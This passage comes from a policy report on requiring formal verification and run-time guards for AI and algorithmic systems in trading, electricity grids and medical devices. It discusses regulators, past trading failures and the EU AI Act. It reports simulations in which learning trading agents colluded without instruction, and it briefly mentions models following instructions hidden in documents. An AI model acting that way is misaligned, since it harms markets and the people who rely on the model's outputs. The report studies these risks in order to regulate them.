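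The firm must also assess its own compliance every year. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, based on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, notes that supervisors lack the resources to examine every firm's algorithms and therefore rely on the firms' own managers. Most of the interviewees' firms had tried hard to comply, but the study lists generous risk limits among the main threats to the controls, along with fatigue, complacency and cost pressure. Proving that a guard enforces its limit would not help if the limit were far too high.

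### ESMA's 2026 briefing

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators that enforce these rules. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how to apply them, including to AI, and interprets algorithmic trading broadly. The rules apply if an algorithm sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves every order. They do not apply to software that only chooses the venue for an order, or to software that suggests an investment to a trader who then decides on the order and places it without an algorithm.

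The rules would therefore not cover a trader who asks a language model for ideas and then types in the orders. They would apply if the model chose the quantity and the trader clicked "approve". Applying them there closes the same loophole that the illustrative grid standard closes.

Firms must retest an algorithm after a "material change", which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, changing a data feed or using the algorithm in a new market.

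ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when a single update raises the average order size by more than 5 per cent. If weekly updates each raise it by 1 per cent, the average order will be about 68 per cent larger after a year, and no update will have triggered a test. The firm could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last tested version. A guard with a fixed limit would also cap the effect of the drift, regardless of how the firm defined a material change.

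Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically. ESMA wants national regulators to check whether firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments, and it wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It says some firms now use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce signals that conventional software turns into orders, often with no human involvement. Firms should consider the full range of possible signals when they set their pre-trade controls. A guard whose proof holds for every signal makes this easier.

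The most detailed guidance covers what ESMA calls hard blocks and soft blocks. A soft block is a warning that a trader may override. A hard block stops any order that exceeds a set limit. A trader cannot override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change. ESMA wants the limits written into the algorithm's code where possible.

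The briefing is not binding, and national regulators can depart from it without explaining why. But ESMA reads RTS 6, which is binding, as requiring hard blocks. A duty to prove that a hard block works would require amending RTS 6. ESMA would normally draft the amendment, and the European Commission would adopt it.

### Proving that a hard block works

A hard block is a run-time guard between the algorithm and the market. Suppose a firm wants the total value of its open orders, T, never to exceed a limit L. Engineers call this an invariant, a property that holds at every moment. When the algorithm proposes an order worth v, the guard sends it only if T + v is at most L.

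As with the insulin guard, engineers prove this by going through every event that can change T. Sending an order raises T by v, but the guard has already checked that the new total is no more than L. T falls when the market fills an order or the firm cancels one. So if T starts the day at zero, it can never exceed L.

The proof is short, but it depends on several facts about the firm's systems that the engineers would also have to establish:

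- Every order passes through the guard, including orders from backup servers and those that traders enter by hand.
- The guard counts an order as open until the venue confirms its cancellation, because the market could still fill it in the meantime.
- Two servers cannot use the same spare capacity. If L is $10 million and T is $6 million, two servers that check at the same moment could each approve a $3 million order and raise T to $12 million.
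- The guard can put an upper limit on each order's value. An order to buy at whatever price is available has no fixed value, so the guard needs to add a maximum price.

The firm could prove all this and still have chosen the wrong invariant. If an algorithm sends $1 million orders one at a time and the market fills each immediately, T never exceeds $1 million, but after 100 orders the firm has bought $100 million of shares. A better invariant limits F + T, where F is the value of the orders filled so far that day. If filled orders are valued at the highest price the firm agreed to pay, each fill moves the order's value from T to F and leaves the sum unchanged, so the same proof works.

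This invariant needs an exception too. The guard should still allow orders that reduce a firm's position, because otherwise a firm that had reached its limit could not sell the shares it had just bought.

A check on single orders alone is much weaker. Trading algorithms routinely slice a large "parent" order into small "child" orders to avoid moving the price. Suppose a firm's only control rejects orders above $1 million, and a trader mistakenly enters a $50 million order. If the algorithm slices it into 500 orders of $100,000, all of them pass. A guard that kept F + T below $10 million would stop the algorithm after 100 slices. If the guard also checked the parent order, it would stop the algorithm before it sent any slices.

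According to ESMA, checking child orders alone "does not meet supervisory expectations". It expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders. The last check is meant to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, as happened at Knight Capital.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty software installation cost it more than $460 million on August 1, 2012.

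Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller child orders and sent them to the market. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had completed an order, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once activated Power Peg.

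When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag in the old way and began sending child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

The trades averaged about 99 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have let most of them through. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could enforce a simple invariant, namely that the shares already traded for a customer, plus those in open child orders, never exceed the number the customer asked for. It would have stopped the router as soon as it had filled the 212 orders.

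Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Its limits for some trading groups also did not count open orders. Staff had to notice problems themselves, using a main monitoring tool that showed positions after the trades had taken place and did not display the limits.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit the losses. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. People struggle to diagnose a fault correctly while it is producing 1,500 trades a second, which is a good argument for a guard that acts automatically.

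Knight's annual certificate had not helped. The firm's compliance review before the market access rule took effect mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A proof of the new code could have failed in a similar way, because only seven of the eight servers ran that code. A verification rule would therefore have to make firms either confirm that every server runs the verified program or place a separate guard after all the servers.

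### The Nordic flash crash, 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but instead created an order for a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks. The trader had typed the intended value into the field for the number of units, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The error coincided with a sudden fall in European share prices that became known as the Nordic flash crash.

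The system issued 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. Most were soft blocks, all of which the trader overrode without having to scroll down. Only 65 were hard blocks, according to the Bank of England's *Final Notice* to the same company.

| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| The trader's intended order | $58 million |
| The order as entered | $444 billion |
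| Left after the first system's hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm for slicing | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but none applied to its total value. The limit for each stock was $2 billion, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without any stock exceeding its limit. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the value of whole baskets since 2013. Even a basket limit of $1 billion, 17 times the intended order, would have stopped this basket before any trading.

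Slicing reduced the damage in this case because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day. When the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received. Even so, a leading index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

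Human monitoring again did little to help. The team watching the trades did not pass on the alerts it received, and a second team's software had filtered out all but eight of them. The second team sent its first email about the problem about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Neither failure involved AI, and preventing them didn't require advanced mathematics. The most important step would have been to enforce a limit on the right total with a hard block. Proof would have added assurance that the block covered every order and that no sequence of events could bypass it. Writing the specification might itself have exposed the gap, because an engineer asked to prove a limit on the whole basket would have found that no such limit existed.

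### The case for formal verification of trading systems

Denis Ignatovich, a former trader, and Grant Passmore, a specialist in formal verification, have argued for more than a decade that financial regulators should ask for proofs. They founded Aesthetic Integration, which sells a verification tool called Imandra, so they have a commercial interest in regulators doing so. In *Creating Safe and Fair Markets* (2015), they complain that regulators demand testing without defining how much is enough. They point out that aviation regulators already refer to formal methods in their standards for safety-critical software.

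Engineers can express several of the proposed trading rules precisely enough to prove that a system follows them. For example, no order may exceed a trader's limit, and a system may not sell short (sell borrowed shares of) a restricted stock. The rules would also cover fairness, such as by forbidding a venue from using information about its customers to give some of them better prices. Checking one such rule for a simple exchange meant analysing more than 400,000 separate regions of its possible behaviour, far more than a person could test by hand.

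One example is UBS, a Swiss bank that ran a dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its orders to the public. UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million to settle charges that included failing to tell all its customers about an order type it had pitched almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders (SEC, 2015). The order type allowed prices in fractions of a cent, so a trader could get ahead of other orders by offering a trivially better price.

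Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, then turned UBS's current public description of the venue into a formal model of about 800 lines. They set out to check whether the rules allowed forbidden prices and whether undisclosed restrictions could prevent two orders from trading. While building the model, they found what seemed to be a contradiction in how the venue ranked orders. Imandra reported it within two seconds and produced an example with three orders at the same price:

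| Orders compared | Which ranks first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Order 1 | They arrived together, and order 2 is only conditional |
| 2 and 3 | Order 2 | Both are conditional, and order 2 is larger |
| 3 and 1 | Order 3 | It arrived earlier |

Order 1 ranks ahead of order 2, which ranks ahead of order 3, which ranks ahead of order 1. No program can sort these orders consistently, so customers could not predict whose order would trade first. Someone looking through records of past trades would struggle to find this kind of fault.

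The result does not prove a fault in UBS's venue, because Ignatovich and Passmore worked only from the public description and had not seen the venue's code or consulted the bank. The passage that ranks conditional orders by size describes the sequence in which UBS invites traders to confirm them. If UBS kept that sequence separate from its main ranking, there was no contradiction, though its description was still unclear. Another of the tool's counterexamples turned out to be a setting that customers could choose.

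A proof could also have caught only part of the original misconduct. Some of the forbidden prices resulted from technical errors, which a verifier could have found. But UBS had deliberately built and marketed the undisclosed order type, so the software worked as UBS intended. A proof would have exposed that problem only if the specification had been based on the SEC's rules or on what UBS told all its customers.

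The case study was entered in an innovation contest run by UBS itself and won first place among 620 companies from 52 countries, according to Passmore (2024). The financial industry has therefore shown some interest in the technique. Passmore's slides also describe verification goals based on MiFID II and on the SEC's disclosure rules for dark pools.

### Regulation AT and the source-code dispute

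The CFTC, which oversees American futures markets, once tried to regulate automated trading in much more detail. In December 2015 it published Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which proposed risk controls, testing and other safeguards for trading firms, brokers and exchanges. In a comment letter, Ignatovich and Passmore's company urged the CFTC to consider formal verification (Aesthetic Integration, 2016).

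The proposal met opposition because it would have required firms to keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect without a subpoena. A trading firm's code can contain its most valuable secrets, and firms feared leaks. Perhaps 90 to 95 per cent of the regulation had at least a fair amount of support, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC’s Petal Walker says Dual Tracking Reg AT’s Source Code Proposal*, but market participants universally criticised the source code requirement.

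The CFTC offered a compromise in a supplementary proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). Officials would have needed either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commission. The industry remained unhappy, and the Futures Industry Association disputed the proposal in a long comment letter in May 2017. The CFTC withdrew the whole regulation in July 2020, in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

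In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three short principles instead. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They must also apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles leave the details to the exchanges and do not require source-code repositories or proofs.

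Proof might have eased the dispute. Ignatovich and Passmore suggest that a firm could give its regulator a proof that a system's specification obeys the rules, together with results from tests comparing the real software with that specification. The firm would not have to reveal how the software works. But the evidence that the software matches the specification would come only from testing, unless the firm also proved that the two were equivalent.

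A simpler solution would be to let regulators inspect only the guard, which is the code that adds up a firm's orders and compares the total with a limit. This code contains no trading secrets, so the firm could hand it over with its proof and keep its strategy private. The CFTC might have met much less resistance if it had demanded only this code. This approach also suits AI trading systems, because an inspector would learn very little about what a neural network will do from reading its parameters.

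The 2020 principles suggest that a verification requirement could also apply to futures exchanges. There are far fewer exchanges than trading firms, so the CFTC could ask each exchange to prove that its own pre-trade controls work. But an exchange sees only the orders it receives. A firm with a $10 million limit at each of three exchanges could place $30 million of orders in total, so the firm or its broker would also need a guard.

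### Why verified firms can still make an unstable market

Even if every firm had a perfect guard, their algorithms could together destabilise the market. As an invented example, suppose that for every 1 per cent fall in prices, each of ten firms sells enough shares to push prices down by a further 0.08 per cent. A fall of 1 per cent then causes a further fall of 0.8 per cent, which causes one of 0.64 per cent, and so on. Including the first, the falls add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 per cent.

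With twelve such firms, the same initial fall would grow to 1/(1 − 0.96), or 25 per cent. With thirteen, each round of selling would be larger than the last, and prices would keep falling until the firms reached their limits, other buyers stepped in or the exchange halted trading. None of the firms would have changed its algorithm or broken its limit. The danger comes from how many firms respond in the same way, which no single firm can see or control.

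*Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects* (Passmore, 2017) attributes flash crashes, such as the American one of May 2010, to this kind of dependence among trading algorithms. Passmore and Ignatovich had proposed that regulators put formal models of trading strategies and venues into a "sandbox" and work out which constraints would prevent a crash. This could be useful for research, but a guarantee would require accurate models of everyone who trades. Firms keep their strategies secret and change them often, and some now learn them from data.

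Recent simulations suggest that AI could make the problem worse. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several trading agents learn by trial and error. The agents earned higher profits than they would have under competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate. In some cases they learned to punish each other for trading aggressively, and in others a shared learning bias led them all to trade too cautiously. Both patterns made the market less efficient.

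Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, gave language models different roles in a simulated stock market, such as value investor or market maker. The models generally kept to their assigned strategies, and the market produced realistic features, including bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could lead many agents to act alike. This matters more if thousands of retail customers use agents built on the same few models, because their orders could move together even though each account is small. The experiments used simulated markets, so they show what could happen but not how often it does in real ones.

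An exchange can enforce some market-wide limits. For example, a ban on trades outside a set price band concerns only the matching engine's behavior, so engineers could prove that the engine obeys it. Such a band can interrupt a crash, but it does not ensure that prices inside it are reasonable. Neither a price band nor a firm's hard block would stop the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found, because each order would be acceptable on its own. Regulators would have to look for collusion in many firms' trading records.

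## Whether sector rules reach general-purpose models

Developers build general-purpose models, such as large language models, for many tasks and sell them to almost anyone. The same model might suggest a switching action to a grid operator, a treatment to a doctor and a trade to a trader. Sector regulators oversee particular products and activities, not the model itself, so whether a verification requirement would apply depends on what the user does with the model and what its seller claims about it.

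### The doctor: intended use and decision support

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intent from the product's claims, marketing and functions. Even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its labelling refers to diseases or its functions suggest clinical decision-making, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

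A company that sells a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions therefore doesn't become a device manufacturer when a doctor asks the chatbot about a rash. The doctor doesn't become one either, because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine mostly to the states. The doctor must still meet professional standards, but nobody has to show the FDA that the model gives safe answers.

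A company that designs a product for doctors may also escape the device rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss the four conditions, which are roughly these:

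1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

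An insulin controller fails the first condition because it reads a glucose sensor. A language model that reads typed notes and suggests a diagnosis could meet all four. If its developer also intended it to interpret X-rays that doctors upload, that function would be a device.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to a language model. The model can cite a guideline and the facts in the notes that seem to fit it, and a doctor can check both. But its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and a busy doctor may not check. The exclusion relies on the doctor's review rather than on evidence about the software, much as NERC's guidance on AI relies on the grid operator's final decision.

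In January 2026 the FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington, critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee had argued that the 2022 version added restrictions not in the statute. Under that version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of several options generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

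The FDA made the change without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say this is unusual when changes are more than minor. They also note that neither this guidance nor a companion document on wellness products specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation.

The effect on a general AI company depends on how it packages its model:

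- **A general chatbot** with no medical claims is probably not a device, however many people ask it about their health.
- **A health assistant for the public** cannot use the decision support exclusion, which covers only tools for professionals. CITI Program describes software that supports patients' and caregivers' decisions as generally a device. The company might still avoid the rules by offering only general information or wellness advice, but an assistant that told people to change their insulin dose would be hard to describe that way.
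- **An assistant for doctors** could meet all four conditions if it works from text and shows its sources.

Some companies choose the regulated route. In March 2026 the FDA gave RecovryAI's patient-facing application a "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with the agency during review. But the Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiplied.

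In August the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA press release, 2026). Under the proposal, the agency would grade devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, responded to the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It agrees with the agency that an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added. But it wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before grading its risk, and not to base that decision solely on the use of generative AI.

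The Chamber's order of steps follows the statute, but it leaves a gap in verification. If the FDA required proof for a type of device, a developer could avoid the requirement by redesigning its product as advice to a doctor. That might improve safety if the doctor caught the model's errors, but if the doctor usually accepted its advice, patients would face much the same risk with less evidence behind the product.

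### The grid operator: covered systems and the cloud

Under NERC's operating standards, a utility has the same duties whether a bad idea comes from a chatbot or an employee, and the chatbot's developer normally has no duties.

The security standards apply only if the tool counts as a covered cyber system, which usually depends on the 15-minute test. They probably don't apply when an operator asks a chatbot to explain a procedure. If the utility connects the same model to its control system, the standards probably apply, even if an employee approves each action.

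The current standards fit such a system badly, because they protect each "programmable electronic device" that a system uses, and most general-purpose models run in a developer's or cloud provider's data centre. Alrich's *NERC CIP and the Cloud* gives the example of a system with 100 devices. If a utility fails to follow its patching procedure on one of them for a month, it is in violation for the whole system. A utility can keep compliance records for each device in its own control room, but not easily for a cloud provider's servers, where a model may run on different machines from one request to the next.

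Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, concludes that device-based standards cannot apply to cloud services. He belongs to the team drafting NERC's proposed solution, a second set of standards called the 100-series. The team first tried to fit the cloud into the existing standards but found that this would require too many changes.

The new standards would run alongside the old ones. A utility would have to use the new standards for any system with a cloud component and could choose them for its other systems. They would cover services as well as devices, and would set security objectives instead of prescribing controls. The utility would explain in a security plan how it meets each objective and keep evidence that it follows the plan. A further standard would cover cloud-specific matters, such as how the utility and its provider divide responsibility.

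NERC published draft text for four of the CIP 100 standards for informal comment in July, but utilities had no obligations under the series as of August, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026).

The 100-series would make it much easier to bring a cloud-hosted model under NERC's rules. A utility could also include a proof in its security plan, since it would be free to choose how to meet an objective. But the example objectives in Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) include restricting access and protecting configurations. A model could meet these and still recommend switching that overloads a line. The guard in the illustrative grid standard would deal with this better, because the utility could run the guard on its own computers and apply it to every action, wherever the model runs.

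Evidence about the model itself would be harder to get. Morgan Lewis notes that proof of compliance may depend on information that a third party controls. According to Energy Central's *NERC CIP*, one of the most important undecided questions in the project is what a cloud provider will be able to supply. ReliabilityFirst's *The emerging risk of NOT using cloud services* suggests that assessments by outside auditors may be essential.

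### The trader: bought-in algorithms and mere advice

The European rules on algorithmic trading don't cover a model that only gives a trader ideas, so the trader's firm doesn't have to test the model as a trading algorithm. Under more general rules, ESMA still expects the firm to have controls against mistaken orders, such as price limits and maximum order sizes.

If the model does set part of an order, the firm is "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the algorithmic trading rules, even if it bought the algorithm from someone else. The firm must understand and control how the algorithm works and how people test and operate it. Its contract with the supplier must give it access to test documents and records. It must also be able to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation there, the European firm is still fully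 responsible for complying.

These duties suit a specialist trading program better than a general-purpose model. A trading firm can test a language model on its own tasks and switch it off, but it doesn't control the design, which the developer chose for millions of other customers. ESMA accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a system it has bought. The supplier can then promise in the contract that the system complies, but the firm remains responsible if it does not.

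Like an American broker, the firm can still prove that its own guard limits the orders the model places, but not that the model's reasons for trading make sense.

### What American bank guidance covers

If the trader works for an American bank, the bank's supervisors may also examine how it manages its models. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on this subject. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

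The guidance would be a weak basis for requiring verification even if it covered general-purpose models. It is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules without using statistical, economic or financial theory, so it would probably exclude a simple guard that adds up orders and compares the total with a limit. Banks still cannot ignore the excluded tools, because a footnote leaves each bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for them, according to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*.

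The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. (It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system's risk by the consequences of failure and how independently it can act, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible basis for deciding where to require proof, but the framework sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

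State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and their umbrella group published similar material for examiners in September, consisting of questions and risk tiers, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Examiners could use such questions to ask a bank for evidence about a guard, but not to make every bank supply a proof.

### Duties without access

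In all three sectors, the company with the duty may know little about the model.

| User | What brings the model under the rules | Who has the duty | What that party can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The seller intends a medical use and no exclusion applies | The device manufacturer | Tests of the finished product, and a proof about its own guard |
| Grid operator | The tool counts as a covered cyber system, though operating limits always apply | The utility | Checks on each action, and security assessments if the provider supplies them |
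| Trader in the EU | The model sets part of an order | The trading firm | Its own tests, a proof about its guard, and any records its contract secures |

The developer can inspect the model's parameters, training data and test results, but has no duties under the sector rules unless it also sells the regulated product. A device manufacturer that rents access to the model may only be able to send it prompts and read the answers, which is not enough for most proofs about the model.

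Separate duties also waste evidence. If 50 utilities each run 1,000 trials of the same model without a failure, each can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Their combined 50,000 trials would lower that limit to about 0.006 per cent, provided they used the same version on similar tasks. No utility has a reason to collect the others' results. A developer could collect them, but none of these rules requires it to.

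A guard, meaning a simple program that checks the model's outputs, avoids much of the problem when the model acts through a narrow channel, such as a dose, a switching command or a trading order. But no simple program can check whether a paragraph of medical advice is right. Sector rules are often weakest for advice too, because they tend to exempt tools that only advise a professional, leaving the professional to judge whether the advice is sound.

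### Contracts and evidence from developers

The most immediate remedy is a contract. Morgan Lewis suggests that utilities may need terms on audit rights, record-keeping, help after incidents and notice of changes, which NERC's current rules do not guarantee. A buyer could also ask the developer to keep a fixed version of the model available, so that earlier test results still apply to it.

Contracts work best for large buyers. A bank may be able to negotiate access to test records, but a small utility will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. A software vendor and a cloud provider may sit between the utility and the developer, each with its own contract. If the developer breaks a promise, the utility can sue or change supplier, but NERC can still fine only the utility.

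Developers could instead give evidence directly to a regulator. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA asks about "foundation model device master files" in its discussion paper. The FDA already accepts master files from suppliers that want to keep technical details confidential from the manufacturers that use their products. A model developer might file its test results and a record of changes once, and several device manufacturers could then refer the FDA to the file.

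This would save repeated work and protect trade secrets. But according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. That division makes sense because a developer cannot test every product its customers might build. The file would also need regular updates. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that monitoring after sale may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's version of it.

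Master files have two weaknesses as a route to verified AI. They are voluntary, so a developer that earns little from medicine may not submit one. A file for a large language model would also contain mostly test results, because nobody can yet prove broad safety properties of such a model. The file could still support a proof about a complete product by establishing facts that the proof assumes, such as which version of the model is running.

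### The EU AI Act

A central regulator could compel developers to provide such evidence. The EU comes closest with its AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models as well as on companies that supply or use AI for high-risk purposes. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce them a year later.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the current dates.

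| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Safety components of critical infrastructure, including electricity supply | High-risk rules from December 2, 2027 |
| AI medical devices that need outside assessment | High-risk rules from August 2, 2028 |
| Algorithmic trading | Not currently a high-risk use |

A grid tool used by a utility is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The Omnibus clarifies that AI which only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as one if its failure would not endanger health or safety. A model that drafts maintenance reports would fit that description more easily than one that advises on switching during an emergency.

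Medical devices were nearly exempted from the AI Act's high-risk rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not. According to Osborne Clarke, the European Commission had also proposed limiting how far the Act applies to medical devices, in a separate reform of the device regulations in December 2025.

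ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually, so the status of trading could change. An AI trading system that deals directly with people may already have to meet the Act's transparency rules, which cover disclosure, not the quality of its trades.

The Act gives companies some, but not all, of the access they need to meet their duties. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limits. But if a utility uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose that its supplier did not intend, the utility takes on the duties of the system's provider. The original supplier must then help by providing information and technical access, but it can avoid much of this duty by clearly stating in its terms of use that customers may not use the system that way.

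The AI Office also has exclusive power to supervise systems built by the developer of the underlying model, with exceptions for sectors such as finance. One authority can then examine both the system and the model. If a utility builds a system on someone else's model, different authorities may again supervise the two.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level, but it does not require proof either. The unfinished technical standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice, so supporters of verification could press for standards that require a proof, or an equally strong quantitative argument, about a system's guard.

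### Sector rules or cross-sector rules

MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, wanted the AI Act's requirements for medical technology to go through the existing device regulations, arguing that this would avoid overlapping duties while keeping standards high. The law firm Baker McKenzie takes a similar view in *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026). It concedes that the Act deals more explicitly with bias and training data quality, but thinks regulators could cover many such concerns with guidance under the device rules. For banking, Harker argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

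The argument for regulating AI by sector is strong where verification is concerned, because a specification has to cover a particular use. A central AI regulator would not know how much power a transmission line can carry or how much insulin a patient can tolerate. The Chamber of Commerce likewise wants the FDA to test devices on defined clinical tasks instead of judging their general "competency". An engineer can sometimes prove that a device stays within a limit on a defined task, but cannot prove that a model is competent in general.

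Supporters of cross-sector rules worry about what sector regulators leave out. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that moving medical devices out of the main part of the AI Act would leave them with a high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk obligations. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that US state attorneys general want Congress to address the risks of AI in finance after federal bank regulators left agentic AI out of their guidance. The Congressional Research Service reports that some participants in the FDA debate want other agencies to help oversee generative AI, or would regulate it more like a health care provider than a device.

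The case for cross-sector rules is strongest for faults in the model itself. If a model invents facts or follows instructions hidden in a document, it may do so for a doctor, a utility and a bank, and each of their regulators might see only a few incidents. Cross-sector rules could require the developer to report the fault once and tell every affected customer. They could also cover a general chatbot that gives medical advice but is not marketed as a medical product.

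For verified AI, it is probably better to combine sector regulation with a cross-sector law. Sector regulators can set the limits and require verified guards, while the cross-sector law makes developers disclose what companies need to know about the developers' models. Some advice would remain that no guard can check. A law could require developers to test such advice and report the results, but those results would not be proof.

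## Waivers when unverified systems perform better

A regulator that requires verification will eventually face an applicant whose unverified system performs better than any verified one. The applicant will probably ask for a waiver, meaning any formal permission not to meet the requirement. Waivers include exceptions, regulatory sandboxes and an agency's announcement that it will not enforce a rule. Regulators in all three sectors already grant them, and a verification requirement would have to stay effective despite this practice.

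### How a performance gap becomes pressure

The performance gap is how much better the best unverified system does a task than the best verified one. A regulator that refuses a waiver gives up that extra performance immediately, and everyone can see the loss. The harm that the refusal is meant to prevent is rare, and if it never happens, nobody can tell whether the refusal did any good.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an unverified insulin controller used across a whole country would save 200 more lives a year than the best verified one. All the controllers run the same model, and each year there is a probability p that a fault in it kills 50,000 users. A waiver allowing its use would change expected deaths by 50,000p − 200 a year, so it would reduce them only if p is below 0.4 per cent, or one such failure every 250 years on average.

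Now suppose that p is really 1 per cent. The regulator should refuse the waiver, because it would cause 500 expected deaths a year and prevent only 200. But the chance of ten years without the failure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the failure did not occur in that time, refusing the waiver would look like a mistake, and the regulator would have to explain 2,000 deaths that the waiver would have prevented.

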